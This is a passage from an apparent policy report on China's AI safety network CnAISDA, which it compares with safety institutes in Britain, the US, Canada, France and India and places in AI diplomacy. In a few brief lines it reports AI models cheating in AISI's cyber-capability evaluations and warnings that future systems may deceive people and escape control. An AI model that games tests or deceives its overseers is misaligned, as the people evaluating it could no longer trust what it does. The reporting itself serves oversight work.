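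A loose network also made a refusal by the foreign institutes less embarrassing, because its members could all go on with their existing work. Beijing had reason, too, not to look like a follower of Britain and the United States. The Japanese institute had even taken its name from English, and Elmgren and Guest expected any Chinese body to need a distinct character. China's body is distinct in being a network and in putting "development" ahead of "safety" in its Chinese name.

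It is less clear that the government was in a hurry. Eight months passed between the BAAI panel and the launch, although the unfinished website suggests that the organisers were working to the date of the Paris summit. There is better evidence that the association cost little, since nobody has found a budget for it. But low cost alone cannot explain why it has eight members, because the government could have appointed CAICT or Xue Lan's institute as its representative at no greater expense, much as it later used the Fudan centre. The wish to be represented abroad explains why a body appeared, and why it did so in Paris with an English website. The explanation for choosing a coalition must lie in the rivalry at home or the scholars' own connections.

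### An unsettled question at home

The Geopolitechs commentator suggested that the network's name might simply reflect a lack of unified leadership on AI safety among Chinese research institutions, and a government that had not fully decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were.

A good deal of evidence from 2024 fits this view. The Third Plenum had called for oversight of AI without saying which body would be responsible. At the start of 2025 Concordia AI was confident that the government would carry out the decision, but listed possible changes to institutions among the main uncertainties. The future of the proposed national AI law was also uncertain. The State Council's plan for 2024 listed it as "under preparation", but that July an official of the national legislature signalled that legislation would be incremental. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research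 organisation FAR.AI, interprets a senior legislator's speech as favouring flexible use of existing rules and local trials over an immediate national law. Beijing and Shanghai had in effect just begun such trials with their own institutes.

Official bodies also differed about what an overseer should look for. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, explained to the state news agency Xinhua what the plenum's decision meant for his field, and mentioned misuses such as leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. Two months earlier CAICT, under the MIIT, had called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears of an AI takeover to justify a testing regime. These positions are compatible, but testing for the first set of risks would need different experts from testing for the second.

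A national testing institute's work would also have overlapped with the CAC's. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, developers must give cyberspace regulators access to a public chatbot before releasing it, and Concordia AI counted 238 registrations of AI systems in 2024. To create a second official tester, the leadership would have had to divide the work between the two or place one under the other, a decision it did not have to make for an association of research institutions.

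The Geopolitechs commentator did not distinguish between a government that was undecided and one that was content with the CAC's checks. If the government was undecided, it would probably revisit the question, and the network would be a placeholder. If it was content, it had already decided and could leave the network as it was for years. Evidence from before the launch does not show which was the case. AI Frontiers reports that by late 2025 an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA, but supporting a body that talks to foreigners does not settle who should supervise Chinese models.

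### Sparing the developers

Singer and colleagues also connect the design to economic policy. They point out that China could take part in international discussions through CnAISDA without imposing binding safety requirements that might make its AI companies less competitive. Growth had become more urgent after the pandemic lockdowns, and the final generative AI rules of July 2023 were less restrictive than the draft. It would also have been awkward to announce a new inspector of frontier models in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The model's success brought DeepSeek's founder meetings with the premier and with Xi.

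DeepSeek cannot have been the original reason, because the name and the idea of a network were already circulating by September 2024. A wish to spare developers new legal duties explains why CnAISDA received no power over them, but it does much less to explain why the body is a network. Like Britain and the United States, China could have created a single institute with a large staff without imposing any such duties.

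The members' work with companies shows the same preference. In December 2024, two months before the launch, 17 Chinese firms accepted voluntary safety commitments through the AIIA. In July 2025 CAICT and other members issued an expanded version at a CnAISDA meeting in Shanghai, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second, so companies were evidently free to stay out.

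### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different people. Scholars may have proposed the network because they wanted a Chinese institute, and officials may have approved it because they wanted China to be represented abroad and did not want to settle a dispute between Beijing and Shanghai. But the state cannot have balanced the membership to keep rivals content if the founders' personal ties determined it, and the leadership cannot have been waiting to choose a supervisor if it had firmly decided to leave developers alone. The table lists the evidence one would expect in each case.

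| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state avoided choosing among rivals | All serious bidders have a place through their parent institutions, and no member receives a national mandate | Central authorities never considered the rival bids, or soon promoted one bidder |
| China needed a cheap representative abroad | Activity follows summits and foreign visitors, and resources stay minimal | The network takes on large domestic tasks with no foreign audience |
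| Nobody had decided who should supervise frontier AI | A later decision on oversight strengthens the network or bypasses it | The leadership had settled the question before February 2025 |
| The state wished to spare developers | Members rely on voluntary promises, and a single institute would have had no more power | Members gain the right to delay or block a Chinese model |
| Scholars built the form open to them | Membership follows personal ties, and activity drops if the founders withdraw | A ministry drew up the list of members |
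| China followed foreign networks | The founders planned a single institute until other countries changed course | Plans for a network came before the foreign examples |

The last row is the easiest to judge. Zeng's announcement came before the French and Indian ones, so China did not get the idea from foreign networks, though it may have noticed them and used them in its favour.

The network's later activities fit several of the other rows at once. Its largest public event in 2025 was the July meeting in Shanghai, attended by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two other Turing Award winners. Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre under the NDRC, gave one of the opening speeches. The guest list is what one would expect of a body for foreign relations. The new voluntary commitments at the meeting are consistent with a state that wanted to avoid burdening its companies, but also with one that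 had not yet decided what to ask of them.

Two pieces of information would help decide between the accounts better than further events of this kind. The first is who drew up the list of eight, and in particular who invited CCID. If Tsinghua drew it up and officials only approved it, the scholars designed the coalition. If a ministry added members, the state was balancing interests, which would explain CCID's presence. The second is which body the leadership eventually makes responsible for the oversight that the Third Plenum called for. If it gives CnAISDA the task, along with staff and access to models, then the loose form of 2025 was a stage on the way to an institute. If it gives the work to the CAC or a new agency and leaves the network as it is, that would mean the government never intended CnAISDA to do more at home.

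## Single institutes and networks in other countries

If being a network caused CnAISDA's weaknesses, the Canadian, French and Indian networks would have them too. But safety institutes also differ in how much money, staff and authority they have at the centre, and choosing a network or a single body does not determine this. The American institute is a single body with a very small budget, whereas Canada's network started with its own funds.

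### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is legally part of the government. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it, so the government could transfer it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 as part of a reorganisation of ministries.

In research plans published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, so the often-quoted budget of £50 million a year is out of date. According to a footnote, the money was meant to "maintain current operations". The government therefore planned to keep the institute at roughly its existing size until 2030, although inflation would reduce what the money could buy.

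A year later, on 24 October 2026, the government changed its mind and promised the institute another £120 million. The promise followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a larger AI package that the finance ministry announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The newspaper did not report how many years the money would cover. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year, raising the planned budget by two-thirds.

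Singer and colleagues (2025) put the institute's staff at more than 100, but DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff alone in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The total must be larger, since the institute also employs people in policy and administration.

The institute's mandate is to study what advanced AI can do and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks. According to DSIT, it has voluntary access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time of the annual report. Taylor's PoliticsHome article *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its position is probably difficult partly because companies that voluntarily share unreleased models might share less with a body that could use the results against them.

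### The American centre

The American institute, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, also exists by executive decision. Congress had not written it into law by June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to do so and to authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate. The centre is the government's main point of contact for companies that want to test their systems or do joint research. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors and represents American interests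 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. As in Britain, it gets access to companies' models through voluntary agreements.

Published figures for the US center's budget differ. The Associated Press reported $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST (2026) gave $11.0 million in a June 2026 budget presentation, and the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) put the operating budget at $15 million. These figures may cover different years or count different things, but even the highest is far below the British institute's budget.

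Some policymakers in Washington think this is too little. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, said that the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration asked to raise the centre's funding to $28.0 million for the financial year 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Even with the increase, the centre would have had about a third of the British institute's planned budget.

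NIST's page gives no staff number for the centre, and the Associated Press describes it only as "tiny". The centre is also less self-contained than its legal position suggests, because NIST expects it to develop evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, among others, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Some of the American government's work on AI risk is therefore spread over several bodies too.

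### Canada, France and India

Canada's government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million in new money over five years. The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, has been responsible for the money from the start and runs the institute from a small office. Much of the research goes through two existing organisations: CIFAR, a research-funding charity that already managed the country's AI strategy, and the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation.

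France announced its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. It brings together four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. Two offices steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises. The government did not create a new legal entity and does not seem to have announced a separate budget at the launch.

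India's IT minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute a day before the French announcement. He described a hub-and-spoke model in which universities and research institutions do the work and the IndiaAI Mission, a programme under the IT ministry, coordinates them. The cabinet had approved about 104 billion rupees for the mission in March 2024, to be spent over five years, mostly for purposes such as computing power. Safe and trusted AI is one of the mission's seven areas, so the institute had government funding, though only a small share of the total.

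Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced their institutes, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might become hard to control. CnAISDA did discuss catastrophic risks at its launch, so in that respect it is closer to the first British and American plans than to the networks it resembles in structure.

### Two separate questions

AI Frontiers likens CnAISDA to the Canadian and French institutes. They divide work in a similar way, but their centres differ. The second column of the table shows where the work is done, and the remaining columns show what each centre has.

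| Body | Where the work is done | Who is in charge at the centre | Formal creation | Money | Staff at the centre | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One institute | Cabinet Office; DSIT until July 2026 | Government decision, 2023 | £60 million planned for 2026/27; £120 million more promised in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff, 2026 | Tests and research on advanced AI |
| United States | One centre, working with other agencies | NIST, under the Department of Commerce | Government decision, 2023; new mandate in 2025 | $10–15 million a year, depending on the source | Small; no official number on NIST's page | Tests for national security risks, voluntary standards, support for American industry |
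| Canada | Research council, CIFAR and the researchers it funds | Industry ministry | Government decision, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Ministry officials | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| France | Four public bodies | Offices under the prime minister and the economy ministry | Government announcement, 2025; no new legal entity | Apparently no separate sum at launch | Officials of the two offices | Evaluation and security of AI |
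| India | Universities and research institutions | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Government announcement, 2025 | Share of the mission's budget | Mission officials | Research on safe and trusted AI |
| China (CnAISDA) | Eight institutions | Apparently Tsinghua University | Founders' launch, 2025; no published government decision | None found, 2025 | None found, 2025 | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

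Whether a country spreads the work across institutions is a poor guide to how strong its central body is. Britain and the United States both have single institutes, but Britain's has about eight times the budget. Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million at 2025 exchange rates, which is not far below the American centre's allocation. Canadian officials can pay for a study of a new risk, although the researchers work elsewhere.

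CnAISDA shares several weaknesses with the other networks. The technical staff work for the member organisations and have other duties, so the centre cannot simply move them to an urgent test. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a member's publication represents the network or only the member. A developer that wants to share a model confidentially has to work out which organisation will hold it and who else will see the results.

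CnAISDA's lack of power over developers has nothing to do with its being a network, since the British and American institutes have none either.

In each of the other networks, a government office coordinates the work and its minister has publicly taken responsibility for it. CnAISDA instead has Tsinghua, a university, at its centre. In France, one of INESIA's two coordinators is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which can give instructions to ANSSI, one of the four members, because ANSSI is part of it. Tsinghua has no such authority over CAICT or the Institute of Automation, which have superiors of their own. It has to persuade them, and it has no known joint budget to offer.

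The missing founding decision is harder to judge, because Chinese ministries do not publish every decision they make. An internal document may name a responsible department, but an unpublished mandate would be less useful than the French or Canadian kind, because foreign institutes and Chinese developers could not refer to it.

### The case for each form

A network can start work sooner than a single institute because its members already have laboratories, staff and test platforms, as CnAISDA's did, and the government does not have to hire a team first. But a network may respond more slowly once it is running. When a company offers a new model two weeks before release, the director of a single institute can reassign people the same day, while a network has to agree on who will do the tests and by what method. A well-funded single institute can also grow quickly. The British one had more than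 100 technical staff within two and a half years of its founding.

The argument for concentrating expertise in one institute is strongest for frontier models, because few people know how to test them and developers are reluctant to share unreleased systems. Three network members seeking access to five companies' models would need up to 15 agreements, while a single institute would need five. A single institute's staff also learn from each test and can compare a new model with earlier ones. But no institute is likely to have the best specialists in biology, cybersecurity and every language spoken in its country. The American centre relies on other departments for some of this expertise. In a network, these specialists can stay in their own laboratories, and members can check one another's findings if they are willing to share them.

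Independence can mean independence from ministers or from industry. A single institute inside a ministry has one chain of command, so one minister can tell it what to publish. The members of a network usually have different superiors and funders, so silencing them all takes more than one order. This helps less in a state where the same party stands above all the superiors. Independence from industry depends mainly on who the members are. A network with company members would have an obvious conflict of interest. CnAISDA avoided this by not including companies, although its members CAICT and BAAI have ties to the industry. A single institute can also have a conflict of interest, since it needs companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

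Supporters of networks can also argue that they survive political change better. A new government can close or redirect a single institute with one decision, but if it loses interest in a network, the members can continue the work with their own budgets. However, their joint work can lapse without anybody deciding to end it and without attracting much notice, whereas a government that closes an institute has to announce the closure and may have to defend it. Singer and colleagues also argue that the Chinese arrangement gives the party flexibility. The same flexibility would make it easy to let the network fade.

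### The American institute after 2024

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 put a single institute, the US AI Safety Institute, to this test. It was absent from the Paris summit at which CnAISDA appeared. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. In June the Commerce Department instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and revised its list of tasks.

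Opinions differed on how much had changed. The president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw bipartisan support behind it. The list, which SSTI, an organisation that follows American innovation policy, reproduced at the time, partly supports him, since voluntary agreements with developers and help with standards both stayed. But the mandate on NIST's page omits the authentication of AI-generated content, one of the institute's original tasks, and a large part of it now concerns promoting American industry. In March 2026 a presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including support for the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. Two concerned security and none mentioned safety, so the centre's view of risk had narrowed even though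 its overall remit had grown.

The testing continued. In April 2026 the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST's list of its recent work, and agreed to support evaluations for the federal government's own purchases of AI. The centre kept its staff and their expertise through a change of government and a change of name, at least for a year, and a network could hardly have done better on this point.

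Its independence held up less well in 2026. In April a new director left within days of starting. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations, and by November it had stopped, according to the Associated Press. The halt may have come later than those reports or been partial at first, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the senator's letter.

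In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published by CNA. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

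Advocates of networks would predict this weakness. One administration could redirect the work, change the leadership and end publication without asking Congress. If several universities and laboratories had shared the task, some would probably have kept publishing. But they would have lost some access to unreleased models, because companies have less reason to share them with institutions that the government no longer supports.

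The British institute complicates the argument, since it has the same form as the American centre and also lacks a statute. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and later its own renaming and move to another department. Its budget stayed well above the American centre's, and the government promised it more money three months after the move. British ministers of both parties wanted an institute that tests models, while the Trump administration was less sure what it wanted one for. When a government is unsure, the legal basis could matter more than the form, which is a reason for Obernolte's bill. A statute would stop an administration from abolishing the American centre or rewriting its basic tasks by announcement, though it would not protect the centre from a small budget or an unsympathetic director.

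The comparable danger in China is that the leadership's priorities change or the network loses the few scholars who hold it together. Each of the eight members would then continue its safety work only as long as its own superiors wanted it.

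## Representing China abroad

CnAISDA's founders can speak to foreigners on China's behalf, and in June 2025 Singer and colleagues called this the association's primary function. It has no known power to give orders to Chinese developers or even to its own members. In October 2025 AI Frontiers described it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

CnAISDA shares even the job of representing China abroad with the state. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi Jinping's special representative, and China, unlike the United States and Britain, signed the summit's final statement, as Concordia AI reported. The network held a side event for scientists and policy researchers. The event was still a departure for Beijing, which had traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, according to Singer and colleagues.

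### The Paris proposals

At the side event CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese:

1. **Governance framework.** The UN would be the central forum, and safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Countries together would keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
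2. **Misuse.** Countries would cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. **Substantial risks.** Scientists and governments would agree on the main risks and on red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Countries would also spend more on safety research.
4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments would share information on safety standards, regulation and technology.
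5. **Technical safeguards.** Governments would set up international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. **Capacity building.** Leading AI countries would help others with infrastructure, platforms for safety testing and policy exchanges.

The third proposal comes closest to the concerns that led Britain to found its institute. In AI safety, a threshold usually means a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The proposal is weaker in the Chinese text, which calls for early warning about such systems but leaves out the thresholds. An expert could then raise the alarm on judgement alone, with no prior agreement on what to measure. The difference may only be a translator's choice, but a foreign institute that wanted to negotiate thresholds would need to ask its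 Chinese counterparts which version they meant.

The founders did not explain how anyone would carry out the proposals. They addressed the proposals to governments and "the international community", and gave no task to CnAISDA or its members. The first proposal is especially ambitious, since no existing body can monitor every advanced system, let alone stop one from operating. The document is better understood as an opening position for talks than as a plan.

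### Fu Ying's article

The day after the launch, the *South China Morning Post* published *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), which it had prepared from a speech by Fu Ying at a summit side event, according to her centre at Tsinghua. Fu described three levels of Chinese concern about AI safety. One was the use of AI in fields such as finance and healthcare, where the government had already issued rules. Another was future risks, which called for international cooperation. The third was political interference, and she accused the United States of consistently trying to block China's technological progress.

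Fu recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that humanity could probably keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that the machines were more likely to win if countries used advanced AI against each other. She thought that American companies led in frontier models and China led in applying AI, and that combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI. She admitted that many people saw no prospect of this.

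Only two short paragraphs of the article deal with the network itself. They mention participation, shared information and dialogue, but no tests or research plans. Fu says much about China's diplomatic position but little about what CnAISDA would do day to day. The trade publication MLex (2025) called the body "semi-governmental" that same day, which is probably how most foreigners understood her statement that it had government support.

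She also defended Chinese companies' preference for open-source AI, which outsiders can download, inspect and run themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who had sat on a panel with her in Paris, worried that criminals could misuse such models. Fu replied that openness helps people find weaknesses sooner, and reported that he accepted this. Her argument is hard to reconcile with the launch document's call to curb the spread of dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A government that wanted both would have to test open models before release and be able to block them, which CnAISDA has no power to do.

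### Two conferences in Shanghai

The network's next major public event was in China, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, where it organised a three-hour plenary session on development and safety. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes this as the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. At the session, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. This was a useful assurance for foreign institutes, but it was still unclear from his statement which department they should contact about a formal agreement.

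The heads of CAICT and CCID, the network's two industry ministry think tanks, took part in the session. CAICT's Yu Xiaohui warned about the misuse of advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. British and American testers worry about the same dangers, so his speech gave foreign institutes a subject in common with an influential Chinese state body. The companies that restated their safety commitments at the session also promised to take part in international dialogue.

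But much of that week's diplomacy took place outside the network. Two Tsinghua institutes, Fu's and Xue Lan's, joined the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and two Oxford groups in hosting a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The workshop was close to the third Paris proposal, but CnAISDA was not a host. Andrew Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety warning that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. Yao also accompanied the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. Foreigners had been able to reach these scholars for years, so it is hard to say what CnAISDA adds.

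On 18 July 2026, during the next WAIC, the network held a smaller, closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. They included members of the British, Dutch, American, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations to the conference, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to evaluate models, whether countries could recognise one another's standards, and what role safety institutes should have. In his opening remarks, Yao said that shared standards and reproducible tests build trust, and that isolation cannot make AI safe.

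The change of format could be read as a loss of status, but a closed meeting also suits officials who would not discuss testing methods in front of cameras. The topics were more practical than those in Paris. The organisers did not name any foreign safety institute among the participants, and members of national delegations do not necessarily work for one. The organisers also announced no agreement or joint project. The meeting is good evidence that foreign officials and experts are willing to talk to CnAISDA, but weak evidence of any further cooperation.

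### Outside the institutes' network

By July 2026, CnAISDA had not joined the international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The same ten founded it in November 2024, when China was left out. Britain became coordinator when the network was renamed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. India has an institute but is not a member either, so China's absence may be partly because the network has not been adding members.

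The network's members hope to agree on how to test AI. Their 2024 mission statement, available as ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, sets out plans for joint work on research, testing and guidance. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished their first guide for outside evaluators. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had also published papers on open questions, such as how to test a complete AI product instead of the model inside it, and how much evaluators should reveal about their methods. That month, CnAISDA was discussing evaluation in Shanghai with people from several of the same countries. Chinese laboratories can read the published guide but had no vote on it, an outcome some Chinese experts had feared in 2025.

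Neither AISI's account of the Seoul meeting nor the organisers' account of the Shanghai dialogue mentions a joint test between CnAISDA and a foreign institute. The limited cooperation so far has involved individual Chinese institutions. Singer and colleagues reported in 2025 that Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and that the British institute had approached Chinese organisations.

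The international group includes networks of existing institutions from France and Canada, and the French institute even signed its paper in its own name. CnAISDA's form therefore cannot be what keeps it out. The likelier obstacles are political reluctance among the members and the lack of a Chinese government office that backs CnAISDA as French government offices back the French institute.

### One contact for eight institutions

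The obvious benefit of CnAISDA for a foreign institute is a single point of contact. At least in principle, an enquiry to Tsinghua can now reach Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the other members. Singer and colleagues thought such a "docking point" could be helpful even if CnAISDA added no new capacity.

CnAISDA's ability to represent China is more limited when a foreign partner wants commitments. If the British institute proposed that both sides test the same model for help with cyberattacks and exchange results before publication, Tsinghua could agree for its own laboratories. But it could not promise that CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, would run the test on time, or that Shanghai AI Laboratory would keep the results confidential. CnAISDA could sign in its own name, but no published charter specifies whom its signature would bind. The British side would probably end up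 negotiating with each participating institution, and CnAISDA would only have helped it find them.

This loose arrangement has some advantages. Foreign officials can attend a CnAISDA event without recognising the association as a state agency, and they can work with one member while avoiding another. American treatment of BAAI has made the second advantage important.

In March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris launch, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology that fall under American export rules, and the government often refuses one. The listing does not apply to the other seven members, and it does not forbid people to talk to BAAI's researchers or read their published work. But a joint test can involve unpublished code, details of attacks or access to a model, some of which could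 fall under the rules.

If CnAISDA had its own staff and computers, an American partner could send such material there and ask for assurances that it would go no further. Because its members do the work, the partner has to find out each time who will receive the material and whether they include a BAAI researcher. The simplest precaution is to deal with Tsinghua or another member alone, which defeats the purpose of a common contact. Singer and colleagues expected the listing to create further barriers to contact with the network's institutions, and also pointed to proposed American laws against research collaboration with China. Members of the American delegation still attended the dialogue of July 2026, but talking has always been easier than sharing material.

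### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built a much larger organisation for its AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference where CnAISDA held its plenary session. On 16 July 2026, two days before the network's closed-door dialogue, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In Paris, Xue Lan had presented CnAISDA as a way of carrying out the same initiative.

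The founding members included Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos. China's foreign ministry did not publish the full list at the signing, but a Brazilian official confirmed that Brazil was taking part, according to El Financiero's *La ‘guerra fría’ de la IA* (2026). By August there were 38 members, and Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China was still inviting other countries to join on 26 October, according to CRI's *La Cina accoglie con favore adesione altri Paesi a Organizzazione mondiale* (2026).

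Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted, before WAICO was founded, that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The prediction has come true for the most visible part of the work. Xi promoted WAICO in person at the 2026 conference and described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, while CnAISDA met behind closed doors. The sixth Paris proposal, on helping other countries build capacity, now fits WAICO better than a group of research institutions, and Fudan University's centre already had a share of that work.

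The two bodies have different counterparts, though. WAICO brings governments together, and none of the founders named above belongs to the institutes' international network. British or Japanese evaluators who want to compare methods with Chinese colleagues have little reason to go through an organisation their own governments have not joined. CnAISDA can invite them without asking any government to choose a side, and this may be more useful to Beijing if Washington sends its letter.

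WAICO may also want technical advice on testing or standards, which CnAISDA's members could supply. No published account of WAICO's founding gives them such a role.

### The dialogue with Washington

In September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a dialogue and a direct channel on AI. Their negotiators had already discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's summit with President Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, and said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

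Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two sides had established the dialogue and were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi again.

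The leaders met there for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version was more general. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quotes Xi as calling on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. These accounts describe a conversation between leaders who also had trade and energy to discuss, not a session of the dialogue with its own delegations, so it is unclear whether the governments met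 their November deadline.

CnAISDA has no publicly announced role in the dialogue. Officials who negotiate tariffs would need technical help to compare methods for testing models, and CnAISDA's members have staff who could provide it. But the government can call on those members directly. The industry ministry can send CAICT, for example, and the cyberspace regulator has its own experience of checking models before release. CnAISDA would be more useful if Beijing wanted to present scientists from several institutions as one group, or to have a channel that could stay open when official talks broke down.

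The second possibility deserves some weight because the official relationship is not secure. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and after the summit Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberspace. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, which leaves little room for the red lines and shared thresholds of the Paris document. Exchanges about testing require less of either government. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

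## Who tests AI models, and with what staff and access

Several members of CnAISDA test AI models, but there is no public sign that the network itself has tested one. In October 2025 AI Frontiers judged that the network was not yet set up to do significant research or evaluations of its own. Unlike the British institute, it had almost no staff, computing power or model access of its own. Two of its members, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, have tested models repeatedly, and accounts of their work show fairly well what they can do and where their access ends.

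### The steps of an evaluation

Anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. Testers of a closed model can use the same paid interface as other customers or persuade the developer to give them more access, such as to an early version or one with the safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards matters when looking for dangerous abilities, since a model that refuses to write a cyberattack for the public may still be able to write one.

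Testers choose which risks to examine and which tasks will represent them, and ideally decide beforehand what score would worry them. They run the tests in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), where they give the model tools and let it try each task several times, because results vary between attempts. Afterwards they read the records to check whether a failure came from the model or from a faulty test, and whether a success was genuine. AISI, the British institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Finally, the testers share their findings with the developer and publish some or all of them, and somebody has to decide how to respond.

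| Step | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | AISI, under voluntary agreements, often before release | Each member separately: companies register with CAICT, while Shanghai AI Laboratory uses open models and public interfaces |
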